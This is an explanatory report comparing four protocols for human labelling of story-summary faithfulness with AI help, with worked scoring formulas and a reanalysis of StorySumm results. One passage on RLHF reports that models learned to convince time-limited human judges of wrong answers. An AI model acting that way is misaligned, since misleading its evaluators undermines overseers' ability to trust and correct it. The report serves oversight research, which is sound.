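# Human labelling of summary faithfulness with AI assistance: binary, critique, debate and hybrid protocols compared

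## What a faithful summary is and how labelling is scored

Large language models write fluent summaries, but some details in them do not match the source text. In faithfulness labelling, a person, the labeller, reads the source and the summary and decides whether the summary is true to the source. Labellers miss many errors, so researchers have tried giving them help from another language model, the assistant model. Whether the help works depends on what counts as an error and how researchers score the labels.

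### Faithful to what?

A summary is faithful when the source text supports every detail in it and no detail misrepresents the source. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tried several labelling methods on the same story summaries. It gave labellers almost exactly the definition above and told them to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that draw out a theme instead of reporting the plot.

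A summary can be true and still be unfaithful to its source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary said the election was in 2016. The year was correct, but including it was unfaithful because nothing in the article supports it. Maynez and colleagues call this an extrinsic hallucination, meaning material from outside the document. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material from the document, as when another model described Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, as a former mayor.

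Maynez and colleagues reported that researchers had no consensus on whether a true addition should count against a summary. They were willing to accept factually correct additions, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their own sample were wrong, so accepting the true ones would have excused few of them. The dispute mostly disappears for fiction, because there are no outside facts to check the plot against.

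Faithfulness is also separate from coverage. Under the labelling guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence is consistent even if it omits some or all of the specific details. A one-line summary of a novel can therefore be perfectly faithful but nearly useless. A labeller who marks a summary down for leaving out the ending is judging coverage instead of faithfulness.

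The standard rule for combining details is strict: one unsupported detail makes the whole summary unfaithful. The instructions to labellers in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) apply it to any inaccuracy, contradiction or unsupported information. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, state it as arithmetic. Score each sentence 1 if it is faithful and 0 if it is not; the summary's score is then the minimum of the sentence scores. A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence gets 0, where an average would give it 0.67. (Zhang and colleagues also found signs that labellers drift towards the average.)

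Long summaries are more likely to fail under this rule. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-sentence summary has only about a 60% chance of being faithful.

It also assumes that every detail has a right answer, but some do not. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a story in which strange figures carry someone off, and a summary that calls them aliens. Many readers find that a fair inference, while others point out that the story never identifies the figures. Neither group is careless, and a forced yes-or-no label hides their disagreement.

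### Errors that look obvious afterwards

The Valentine story in StorySumm is less than a page long. The narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and she says yes. The next day he notices that she is due in half an hour and he has not started cooking. He searches the pantry, settles on pasta with white sauce, plates it and lays a white rose beside it. She arrives and says, puzzled, that there is only one plate. He stabs her, carves out her heart, sets it on the plate and eats it, as he has done with a new valentine every year.

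In ChatGPT's summary of a story, the narrator "prepares a meal for her", but in the story itself he prepares the meal for himself, and her heart is part of it. Subbiah and colleagues compared three groups' verdicts on this summary, and only the experts, who were three of the study's own authors, caught the mistake.

Anyone who knows where to look can confirm the error in seconds, because the story mentions only one plate. A labeller without the hint must check every detail of the summary against the whole story, and this detail is easy to accept without checking. People often cook dinner for a date on Valentine's Day, and the narrator's account fits that reading until the plate is mentioned. The rest of the summary's sentence correctly describes a stabbing, so a labeller probably checks the stabbing, finds it in the story and moves on.

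Across their data, Subbiah and colleagues found that the errors everyone caught tended to concern the main events of a story. Errors that were harder to catch often involved small details or slight changes in meaning, such as a wrong pronoun, that a reader skips over.

Finding an error takes far more effort than confirming one. This is the best argument for AI help, because when a model points out an error, the labeller can check it without having to trust the model. Problems arise when the model gives a convincing argument that something is an error when it isn't.

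### What a missed error costs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that they rate highly. If labellers approve the dinner for two, training rewards the model for writing it. The Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) warns that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good.

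In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with people who had a few minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task.

Researchers also use labels to test automatic checkers, programs that judge faithfulness without a person. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 of them mislabelled (6.7%) and another 159 ambiguous (9.1%). When they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, a specialised checker called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Developers also use such checkers to supply the reward signal in training, so a bad label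 can affect a model even if no labeller rates that model's output.

Developers also rank summarising models by the share of their summaries that labellers call faithful. A lenient labeller makes all the models look better and more alike than they are. The calculation of how much is below, with the scoring formulas.

### Giving the labeller help

Research on AI-assisted labelling is part of a wider field called scalable oversight, which studies how to judge AI outputs reliably when unaided people find them hard to evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant making good use of the limited time people have to oversee training. Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), meant supervising systems that may outperform people at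 most of the skills a task needs. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest just processing a large number of items.) Checking a summary of a short story is a modest case of this problem. It is convenient for testing forms of help because labellers can understand the story but still miss things in it, and slow, careful reading can usually settle afterwards who was right.

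This report compares four protocols for collecting labels. In the binary protocol, the labeller reads the source and the summary and judges the summary faithful or unfaithful, with no AI help. In the critique protocol, the labeller also reads a model-written critique of the summary before giving the verdict. In the debate-style protocol, the labeller reads a possible error along with model-written arguments for and against it being a real error. In the hybrid protocol, a model lists several possible errors, and the labeller accepts or rejects each one before judging the summary as a whole.

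### Scoring labels against the right answer

If the right answers are known, every label falls into one of four cells: true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. "Positive" here means faithful, as in Subbiah and colleagues' definitions of precision and recall.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Really faithful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
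| Really unfaithful | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

A false positive is a missed error, and a false negative is a false alarm. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all labels that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of summaries labelled faithful that really are.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of faithful summaries that the labeller recognised.
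- Recall for unfaithful summaries = TN / (TN + FP), the share of bad summaries that the labeller caught.
- Balanced accuracy = the average of the two recalls.

In an invented example, Anna labels ten summaries, eight faithful and two unfaithful, and calls them all faithful. Her accuracy and precision are both 8/10, or 80%, and her recall for faithful summaries is 100%. She could get these scores, which look competent, without reading any of the summaries. Her recall for unfaithful summaries is 0 out of 2, so her balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as the average result of flipping a coin.

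Ben catches both unfaithful summaries but wrongly flags two faithful ones. He labels eight of the ten summaries correctly, so his raw accuracy is the same as Anna's. His recall is 6/8 on faithful summaries and 2/2 on unfaithful ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 87.5%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for this reason and because it does not depend on how many items of each kind are in the test set. They show how it matters for ranking models. A labeller who catches half of all unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 70%. If model X writes unfaithful summaries 20% of the time and model Y 40% of the time, the labeller will flag 0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 18% of X's summaries and, by the same calculation, 26% of Y's. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 8. The shrinking factor, 0.4, is the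 catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rate of missed errors and the rate of false alarms, which may not suit someone who mainly fears missed errors. Reporting the two recalls separately is more informative in that case. When one class is small, a single label can also change the score a lot. If Anna had caught just one of the two bad summaries, her score would have risen from 50% to 75%.

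### Scoring labellers against each other

Often nobody knows the right answers, and researchers report how well the labellers agree instead. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who both say "faithful" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, for two sets of labels, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two labellers agree. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. If the first labeller says "faithful" with frequency a and the second with frequency b, then Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

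Suppose Carla and Dev label the same ten summaries, and each flags a different one as unfaithful. They agree on eight out of ten. Each says "faithful" 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, slightly more than their actual 80%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, caution that kappa can be near zero even at 85% agreement when nearly all the items are of one kind.

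Fleiss's kappa handles more than two labellers. Let n labellers judge each summary, and let f of them call a particular summary faithful and u call it unfaithful. The agreement on that summary is the share of pairs of labellers who match:

P = [f(f − 1) + u(u − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

With three labellers, P is 1 when they are unanimous and 1/3 when they split two to one. Pₒ is the average of P over all the summaries. Pₑ is q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of all labels that are "faithful". The formula for κ is the same as before. If three labellers unanimously pass seven summaries, unanimously flag one, and split two to one in favour of the remaining two, then Pₒ is 0.867, q is 25/30, Pₑ is 0.722 and κ is 0.52. Because Fleiss's kappa pools the labels, it does not account for differences in how readily each labeller says "unfaithful", as Cohen's does. Vanbelle and colleagues note that it is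 strictly a generalisation of an older measure, Scott's pi, not of Cohen's kappa.

A common convention calls agreement scores from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and scores above 0.80 "almost perfect". The cut-offs are a matter of opinion, and they describe only agreement.

Labellers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. If Carla and Dev had both flagged just one summary, the same one, and it was one of the eight faithful ones, they would agree on everything and kappa would be 1. But they would have missed both real errors and wrongly flagged a faithful summary, giving each a balanced accuracy of about 44%, worse than Anna's.

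Kappa is useful because it needs no answer key. Balanced accuracy does need one, and the key is itself a set of human labels, so it is wrong wherever the people who made it missed an error. The three labellers who judged the StorySumm summaries sentence by sentence reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85 but still missed the error about the valentine's dinner.

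## How four protocols were run on the same story summaries

Subbiah and colleagues presented StorySumm at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2024. They mainly wanted a benchmark for automatic checkers, and they compared labelling protocols because the benchmark needed an answer key they could trust. The comparison is therefore uneven. The hybrid protocol covers the whole dataset, but the team tried the binary, critique and debate-style protocols on only a third of it before rejecting them, and reports them in an appendix.

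### The stories and the summaries

The stories come from r/shortstories and r/shortscarystories, two Reddit forums where amateurs post their fiction. Subbiah and colleagues skipped posts marked as unsuitable for work and posts with fewer than three upvotes, and removed stories they found too ambiguous to agree on. That left 32 stories averaging 767 words. The team wanted stories short enough that they could afford to have several groups of people read them, and obscure enough that no model was likely to have trained on summaries of them. With a well-known book like *Pride and Prejudice*, a model could write a fairly good summary from study guides alone.

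Each story has summaries by three different models, for a total of 96. The summaries average 139 words, or about six sentences. The prompts asked only for a summary of the story, so the models made the errors without being told to.

The dataset has two parts. In the validation part, three older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude-2) summarised 11 stories, giving 33 summaries. In the test part, three models that were newer at the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3) summarised the other 21, giving 63 summaries. (The paper's text gives 22 stories and 66 summaries for the test part, but only the figures in its tables add up to the totals of 32 stories and 96 summaries.) The dataset is split because some automatic checkers need labelled examples to tune a threshold. Only the 33 validation summaries went through all four protocols.

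Thirty-three summaries is a small sample, and the summaries are not independent of each other. In one story, the narrator visits their mother's grave and hears her call them a brat and complain that they scratched the closet she "gave" them. The narrator replies that at least she can't hurt them or Hector anymore. All three older models described the visit as fond or comforting. A labeller who also thinks the mother was kind will probably mislabel all three summaries.

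### What the labellers saw

In every protocol the labeller read the story and the summary and answered the same question, whether the information in the summary was consistent with the story. The instructions varied slightly between protocols but included a worked example showing that a very small detail could make a summary inconsistent. In the example, soldiers shoot six cabinet ministers against a hospital wall. One minister has typhoid and can't stand, so they shoot him as he sits in a puddle. A sample summary that has him sitting is marked consistent, and one that has him lying down is marked inconsistent.

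| Protocol | Labellers | What they read besides the story and the summary | Summaries labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4 | Nothing | 33 |
| Critique | 4 | One critique by Claude | 33 |
| Debate-style | 5 | One possible error from GPT-4, with an argument for and an argument against | 33 |
| Hybrid | 3 | A list of possible errors from GPT-4 | 96 |

In the binary protocol, four people each gave one verdict on the whole summary. The verdict does not show which detail a labeller objected to, so two labellers can agree that a summary is unfaithful for different reasons.

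In the critique protocol, four people also read a critique by Claude, Anthropic's model. Subbiah and colleagues print a sample critique for a story in which Daniel sees a mermaid on a rock, crashes his boat trying to reach her and wakes up in hospital. Claude retells the plot in the first half of the critique. It then correctly points out that the summary has Daniel agreeing to go to rehab the first time he wakes up, while in the story he agrees only the second time. Claude calls this a minor inconsistency, says the summary may be missing some details, and concludes that the summary is consistent apart from that one error.

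The strict rule doesn't allow for an "apart from", so Claude leaned towards the wrong verdict even though it found the error. The missing details are a matter of coverage, not faithfulness. A labeller who goes back to the story to check when Daniel agrees will get the right answer, but one who skims to the critique's conclusion will get the wrong one. The critique is also mild. Claude was free to approve of the summary, and an approving critique gives the labeller nothing specific to check.

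The debate-style protocol limited the help to a single possible error, and GPT-4 wrote the arguments on both sides. The printed sample is again about Daniel. The possible error is the summary's claim that he hits a frozen person and falls unconscious. GPT-4 first argues that this is an error because Daniel does hit a "frozen" person while manoeuvring the boat, but is knocked out by crashing into the rocks. Arguing the other side, it suggests that someone might mistakenly connect the two events, then concedes that they are distinct.

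So both arguments in the sample support the same answer. This is harmless here because the answer is right, but neither side rebuts the other, and the side with the weaker case concedes in its second sentence. The format has another weakness that better arguments would not fix. If GPT-4 picks a detail that is correct and the summary has an error elsewhere, the labeller reads two paragraphs about the wrong sentence and must still remember to check the others.

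### How GPT-4 produced the hybrid list

The hybrid protocol offered several possible errors at once, on the theory that a longer list is more likely to contain a real one. Subbiah and colleagues gave GPT-4 the story and the summary with two prompts. One asked for as many inconsistent details as it could identify, and the other for the single most inconsistent detail. Both also asked for arguments for and against each detail. The researchers then combined the possible errors from both prompts into one list, without the arguments.

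Both prompts contained a worked example about a man who acquires all the money in the world, loads it onto a spaceship and accidentally flies into the sun. The sample summary says that he becomes "an angry sheet of fire", but in the story that phrase describes the sun on his view screen. The example shows GPT-4 how to write up this error. It does not mention a second error in the summary, which says that he employs the whole population of the world, when in the story he employs a quarter of it.

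Both prompts also included the instruction "You must identify a possible inconsistency" and told GPT-4 not to reply that there was none. This is a sensible way to stop a model from approving a summary too easily, as the chattier critique of Daniel's summary nearly did. But it also means that GPT-4 will list errors for a perfectly faithful summary, and all of them will be false.

Three labellers worked through each list. The screen introduced the items as possible inconsistencies generated by AI, but labelled each one a "Detected Inconsistency", which sounds more certain. Each item had two prompts, one for explaining why it was correct and one for explaining why it was incorrect. The labeller wrote a short response to every item and then judged the summary as a whole. In one item on the sample screen, the summary said that a man on a park bench is "transported to different moments in his life",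 and GPT-4 flagged this as giving the impression of actual time travel. To respond, a labeller has to decide what impression the phrase gives, which is harder than looking up whether Daniel agreed to go to rehab.

A longer list of claimed errors is more likely to include a real error if the summary has one, but it also gives the labeller more chances to accept a false claim about a faithful summary. Suppose a labeller correctly dismisses each false claim 90% of the time, independently of the others. A faithful summary is then judged faithful 90% of the time with one item on the list, 73% (0.9³) with three, and 53% with six.

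The protocols differ in several ways at once. Compared with the debate-style protocol, the hybrid protocol has more possible errors, no arguments, a compulsory written response and two fewer labellers. If it does better, we can't tell from this design which of those changes helped. The critique protocol also used a different assistant model, from the same family as Claude-2, which wrote a third of the summaries.

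### Turning votes into one label

Subbiah and colleagues state a rule for combining labellers' votes on a whole summary only once, in describing a trial they ran to decide where to hire labellers. Four people judged each summary, and it counted as faithful if at least three of them said it was, so a two–two split made it unfaithful.

That trial is almost certainly the binary protocol under another name. In both, 64% of summaries were labelled faithful. The authors' own figure in the trial, 45%, also matches their figure for the 33 validation summaries, but not their 55% for all 96.

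The paper gives no voting rule for the critique, debate-style and hybrid protocols. A simple majority is the obvious guess for groups of three or five labellers. The critique protocol has four, so a majority rule also needs a way to settle ties, and that choice can matter a lot. If each of the four independently has an even chance of catching a particular error, the group catches it 69% of the time when two objections are enough to mark the summary unfaithful, but only 31% of the time when three are needed. It would have been natural to reuse the binary protocol's rule for the critique protocol, which would make the two comparable in this respect, but we can only assume that it was reused.

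### The first reference labels

Subbiah and colleagues needed correct answers to score the protocols against, and they ended up with two sets. They built the first from the judgements of three labellers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who assessed all 96 summaries sentence by sentence for $100 each.

Candidates had to pass a short test. In the test story, the narrator spends an evening with a grieving friend and a bottle of whiskey, and the last line reveals that the narrator is dead and the friend has been sitting at the narrator's headstone. A four-sentence summary gets the twist right but adds a promotion that the friend never mentions. Candidates had to accept two of the summary's sentences, reject the one with the promotion, and recognise the last as commentary.

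Each labeller marked every sentence of a real summary as consistent, inconsistent or "just commentary", and explained each inconsistency in a line or two. The researchers also asked for an overall verdict, but built the reference labels from the sentence judgements. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of the three labellers marked the same sentence as inconsistent.

Because two votes must fall on the same sentence, a summary counts as faithful if all three labellers object to it but each picks a different sentence. The rule filters out one person's slips and odd readings, but it also discards any real error that only one person noticed. Subtle errors are the most likely to be discarded this way.

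The researchers applied the one-error rule to the sentence-level labels afterwards. In the binary, critique, debate-style and hybrid protocols, labellers had to apply the rule themselves, and there is evidence that people don't do this reliably. Zhang and colleagues took four benchmarks with human verdicts on whole summaries and had five language models judge the same summaries sentence by sentence. For all five models, the human verdicts on two of the benchmarks correlated better with the average sentence judgement than with the lowest. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for three of the five models. Someone judging a whole summary may therefore notice the same flaw as a sentence-level labeller but pass the summary because the rest of it is fine.

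### The experts

Three of the study's authors also labelled every summary before looking at anyone else's labels. They call themselves experts because they have experience in faithfulness research and a reason to be careful.

At first, all three labellers agreed on only 46% of the labels. The other 54% must have been two-to-one splits, so the average agreement between pairs was 0.46 + 0.54/3 = 0.64. Their verdicts were close to evenly divided between faithful and unfaithful, so chance alone would give about 0.50. That puts Fleiss's kappa a little under 0.3, and Subbiah and colleagues report 0.27. The sentence-level labellers' figure was much higher, at 0.85, but their question was easier because two people can agree about five sentences out of six and still disagree about the summary.

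The experts then discussed each disagreement until all three agreed. This works well for errors that are obvious once someone points them out. The one expert who noticed that the valentine story had only one plate could show the other two. The procedure is less convincing for borderline cases, where the outcome may depend on who argues best or gives way first.

### The expanded reference labels

The second set of labels combines the results of three methods. A summary counts as unfaithful if the sentence-level labellers or the experts called it unfaithful, or if the hybrid labellers accepted an error that the authors checked and confirmed.

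The authors checked only the hybrid errors in this way, because they regarded the other two methods as established. For example, GPT-4 listed three errors in the summary of a story about a curse. All three were false, but the labellers accepted one, which claimed that Hope is not a victim of the curse because Margaret cursed Hope's father. The authors removed it because Hope says in the story that Margaret "cursed me to this life".

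The sentence-level labellers found 35 unfaithful summaries. The experts added 19 and the hybrid protocol another 6, for a total of 60 of the 96. The hybrid labellers originally called 65 summaries unfaithful, and 15 of those count as faithful in the expanded set.

Some of the additions are more convincing than others. Only the hybrid labellers caught the error in a summary that says a man rejects the protagonist and calls her a Karen. In the story, the man rejects her but his husband calls her a Karen, so the summary is plainly wrong. Only the experts objected to "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The story says the terrier knew that his name was Tomorrow, but the reader can work out that he had misunderstood someone saying "I'll see you tomorrow". It seems debatable whether the summary is wrong to give Tomorrow as his name.

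Many cases are debatable in this way. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah and colleagues returned to the dataset's 568 summary sentences, and two members of the team marked each one as objective or subjective. Most of the sentences originally labelled unfaithful were also marked subjective. The team sorted the causes of subjectivity into four types: wording that only partly overlaps in meaning with the story's, a small detail that the summary assumes, a missing step in a chain of causes, and an explicit statement of something the story leaves open. The first type was the most common. The expanded labels probably contain more of these cases than the first set, since they add errors that at least one careful group had missed.

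The way the expanded set was built also favours some methods over others. Every summary that the sentence-level labellers or the experts called unfaithful is unfaithful by definition, so neither group can have a false alarm. The binary, critique and debate-style protocols added nothing to the set, so if a labeller who had read Claude's critique spotted a real error that everyone else missed, it would count as a false alarm. The hybrid protocol falls in between, because the real errors it found count, but the researchers could still reject its other findings.

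### Easy and hard errors

Subbiah and colleagues divide unfaithful summaries into easy and hard ones, but "easy" and "hard" mean different things in the two sets of labels.

In the first set, a summary is easy if all three sentence-level labellers marked the same sentence, and hard if only two did. In the expanded set, a summary is easy if the sentence-level labellers, the experts and the hybrid labellers all called it unfaithful, even if they objected to different things. It is hard if at least one of those groups called it faithful.

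| | First reference labels | Expanded reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| **All 96 summaries** | | |
| Faithful | 61 | 36 |
| Unfaithful, easy | 14 | 20 |
| Unfaithful, hard | 21 | 40 |
| **The 33 validation summaries** | | |
| Faithful | 18 | 8 |
| Unfaithful, easy | 9 | 10 |
| Unfaithful, hard | 6 | 15 |

One of the 14 summaries that were easy under the first definition became hard under the second because the experts passed it. At least seven of the 20 that are easy under the second definition were hard under the first. A protocol's catch rate for hard errors therefore can't be compared across the two definitions.

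The change in the number of faithful summaries affects the four-protocol comparison more. Ten of the 33 validation summaries went from faithful to unfaithful, which left only eight faithful ones. Each accounts for 12.5 percentage points of a protocol's recall for faithful summaries, and so 6.25 points of its balanced accuracy.

Under the second definition, an error counts as easy only if the sentence-level labellers, the experts and the hybrid labellers all caught it. Their 100% catch rate on easy errors in the expanded set is therefore guaranteed and tells us nothing about their accuracy. The catch rate is informative for the binary, critique and debate-style protocols, because they had no part in defining the class.

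## What the four-protocol comparison found

Measured against either set of reference labels, labellers using the binary and hybrid protocols were more accurate on the 33 validation summaries than those using the critique and debate-style protocols. Binary scored highest against the first set and hybrid against the expanded set.

| Protocol | Balanced accuracy, first reference labels | Balanced accuracy, expanded reference labels | Faithful summaries passed (of 8) | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 25) |
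|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 71.7% | 74.0% | 8 | 12 |
| Critique | 65.6% | 49.2% | 5 | 9 |
| Debate-style | 52.2% | 63.3% | 5 | 16 |
| Hybrid | 68.3% | 85.8% | 7 | 21 |

The counts in the last two columns use the expanded labels and are reconstructed, because Subbiah and colleagues published only percentages. For the critique protocol, they report a recall of 0.62 on eight faithful summaries, so the number correctly labelled must be five. They also report catch rates of 70% on the ten easy errors and 13.3% on the 15 hard ones, which means seven easy and two hard errors were caught, or nine of the 25. The average of 5/8 and 9/25 is 49.25%, in line with the published score. The same calculation also reproduces the published scores for the other three rows.

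Binary labellers flagged 12 summaries, all of which contained an error. But they marked another 13 unfaithful summaries as faithful, ten of which were hard.

Critique labellers flagged 12 summaries, as many as the binary labellers, so reading Claude's critiques didn't change how strict they were overall. But three of the summaries they flagged were faithful, and they caught three fewer unfaithful ones. They did as well as the binary labellers on easy errors (seven of ten) and worse on hard ones (two of 15, against five). Subbiah and colleagues worried that people might rely on the critique instead of checking the story. The results fit that worry, but the scores alone don't show whether labellers made mistakes on the same summaries as Claude.

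Oddly, the debate-style labellers caught ten of the 15 hard errors, twice as many as the binary labellers, but only six of the ten easy ones. Perhaps they focused on the one detail that GPT-4 had picked and so missed plain mistakes about the plot. With so few summaries, the gap between 67% and 60% could also be due to chance.

Debate-style labellers got 21 of the 33 verdicts right, more than binary (20) and critique (14) but fewer than hybrid (28). Someone who flagged all 33 without reading them would get 25 right, more than every protocol except hybrid.

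### The ten summaries that changed sides

Both score columns come from the same verdicts, so they differ only because the expanded labels changed ten summaries from faithful to unfaithful.

Binary labellers passed 15 of the 18 summaries that are faithful under the first labels and all eight that are faithful under the expanded labels, so they passed seven of those ten and flagged three. The same subtraction shows that critique labellers flagged one of the ten, debate-style labellers seven and hybrid labellers eight. Each of those flags is a false alarm under the first labels but correct under the expanded labels, which is why the hybrid score rises by 17 points and the critique score falls by 16.

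The debate-style protocol shows how much depends on the key. Against the first labels, its labellers passed 8 of 18 faithful summaries and caught 9 of 15 unfaithful ones. Cohen's kappa between their verdicts and the reference labels works out as follows:

- Observed agreement: Pₒ = (8 + 9) / 33 = 0.515.
- The labellers called 14 of the 33 summaries faithful, and the reference set has 18 faithful ones, so Pₑ = (14/33 × 18/33) + (19/33 × 15/33) = 0.231 + 0.262 = 0.493.
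- κ = (0.515 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.04.

This matches the published value. It means the labellers did hardly better than someone calling 14 summaries faithful at random. The same 33 verdicts have a kappa of 0.21 against the expanded labels.

It is unclear which key to prefer. Of the ten summaries whose labels differ, the experts flagged seven and only the hybrid labellers flagged the other three, and some of the added errors are matters of interpretation. One way to avoid the choice is to use only the 23 summaries that have the same label in both keys. Hybrid labellers judged 20 of these correctly, binary labellers 17, debate-style labellers 14 and critique labellers 13. This comparison still slightly favours hybrid, because it leaves out the three summaries that only hybrid labellers flagged, which would count as false alarms if the authors had not confirmed them.

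### Results on all 96 summaries

Subbiah and colleagues have labels for the whole dataset from the sentence-level labellers, the experts and the hybrid labellers. These counts are also reconstructed from percentages and use the expanded labels.

| Labels | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged (of 36) | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful summaries no other group caught |
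|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 35 | 0 | 79.2% | 2 |
| Expert | 43 | 0 | 85.8% | 4 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 15 | 70.8% | 6 |

The two zeros are there by construction. Hybrid labellers caught more unfaithful summaries than any other group, but had the lowest balanced accuracy because they also wrongly flagged 15 faithful ones.

Their overall score of 70.8% is well below the 85.8% they scored on the validation part. On the other 63 summaries, they scored 66.4%. They caught errors there about as often as on the validation part, 29 of 35 (83%) against 21 of 25 (84%). Their score was lower because they wrongly flagged 14 of the 28 faithful summaries, compared with one in eight on the validation part.

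Chance could explain some of this. If the 15 false alarms had fallen at random among the 36 faithful summaries, the eight faithful summaries in the validation part would have had at most one about 6% of the time. GPT-4 may also have raised more objections to the other 63 summaries because newer models wrote them, they are longer (149 words on average instead of 120), and the stories are longer too. Finally, the team tried several protocols on the validation part and kept this one. If they kept it because it scored well there, its score would likely be lower on new summaries.

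The four-protocol table shows hybrid's most favourable result. If its labellers had raised false alarms on the validation part at their overall rate, 15 in 36, their balanced accuracy there would have been about 71%, slightly below binary's 74%. Binary's accuracy might also have been lower on the other 63 summaries, but Subbiah and colleagues did not report a human binary score for them.

### How much could be chance?

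Balanced accuracy averages two recalls, so its standard error combines the uncertainty in both:

SE = ½ √[ r(1 − r)/8 + s(1 − s)/25 ]

Here r is the share of the eight faithful summaries that the labellers passed, and s is the share of the 25 unfaithful ones that they caught. For the critique protocol, r is 0.625 and s is 0.36, which gives a standard error of 9.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, in each direction, so critique's true balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 68%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the eight faithful summaries.

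Even this interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests to see how often the usual interval contains the true value. That interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With 100 test items, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

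The formula fails for a perfect score. Binary labellers passed all eight faithful summaries, so r(1 − r) is zero and the formula gives no uncertainty in their recall. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which puts the true recall between 68% and 100%. Critique labellers passed five of the eight, which gives a Wilson interval of 31% to 86%, so the two intervals overlap.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that can compare two protocols directly. It starts by treating every possible recall as equally likely, then updates on the counts. Applied to the table above, it gives a probability of about 97% that binary is really more accurate than critique, and about 89% that hybrid is more accurate than binary. This is decent evidence that these critiques reduced accuracy, and weaker evidence that the hybrid list improved it.

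Those probabilities depend on the expanded labels being correct and the summaries being independent. But each story has three summaries, so verdicts on the same story may be correlated. A correlation of 0.3 would widen critique's interval from 19 points either way to roughly 24. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated this situation, using sets of questions about a shared passage. Only a Bayesian model that allowed some passages to be harder than others got the uncertainty right.

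The intervals also don't account for which people did the labelling. Each protocol had three to five labellers, and different people might have produced different scores. Subbiah and colleagues list this as a limitation and explain that repeating the experiments with new people would be expensive.

### Hybrid's part in its own answer key

One problem with the expanded labels is that hybrid labels helped to build them, which gives the hybrid protocol an advantage over the other three. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more accurate than it is when it is also part of the reference standard used to judge it.

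In the validation part, the sentence-level labellers flagged 15 summaries as unfaithful and the experts added seven, for a total of 22. The expanded set has 25, so the other three came from the hybrid labellers alone. If those three are counted as faithful, the hybrid labellers caught 18 of 22 unfaithful summaries and passed 7 of 11 faithful ones, and their balanced accuracy drops from 85.8% to 72.7%.

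Binary's score on this reduced key depends on how many of the three summaries the binary labellers flagged, which the published figures don't show. It would be 77% if they flagged none, 70% if they flagged one, and 57% if they flagged all three. Binary could therefore score higher or lower than hybrid on this key.

The reduced key underrates hybrid if the three errors are real. The authors did check those errors, but they already knew what the hybrid labellers had objected to. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls a related problem diagnostic review bias: a positive result can lead the people who set the reference standard to look harder for disease. The authors did not recheck the other protocols' flags in this way, so any of the flags counted as false alarms, three from debate-style labellers and three from critique labellers, could be a real error.

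Under an answer key built only from the sentence-level and expert labels, 54 of the 96 summaries are unfaithful. Hybrid labellers caught 44 of them but also flagged half of the 42 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 66%.

The experts' clean record is equally artificial. Even after discussing their disagreements, they passed 11 of the 35 summaries that the sentence-level labellers had flagged. The expanded key counts all 11 as errors the experts missed, but if the experts were right about some of them, the sentence-level labellers raised false alarms on those.

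### Other differences between the protocols

The protocols differed in the assistant model, the amount of help and the number of labellers, as well as in the format of the help. Even with a perfect answer key, the comparison could therefore not show that the format caused the differences in accuracy.

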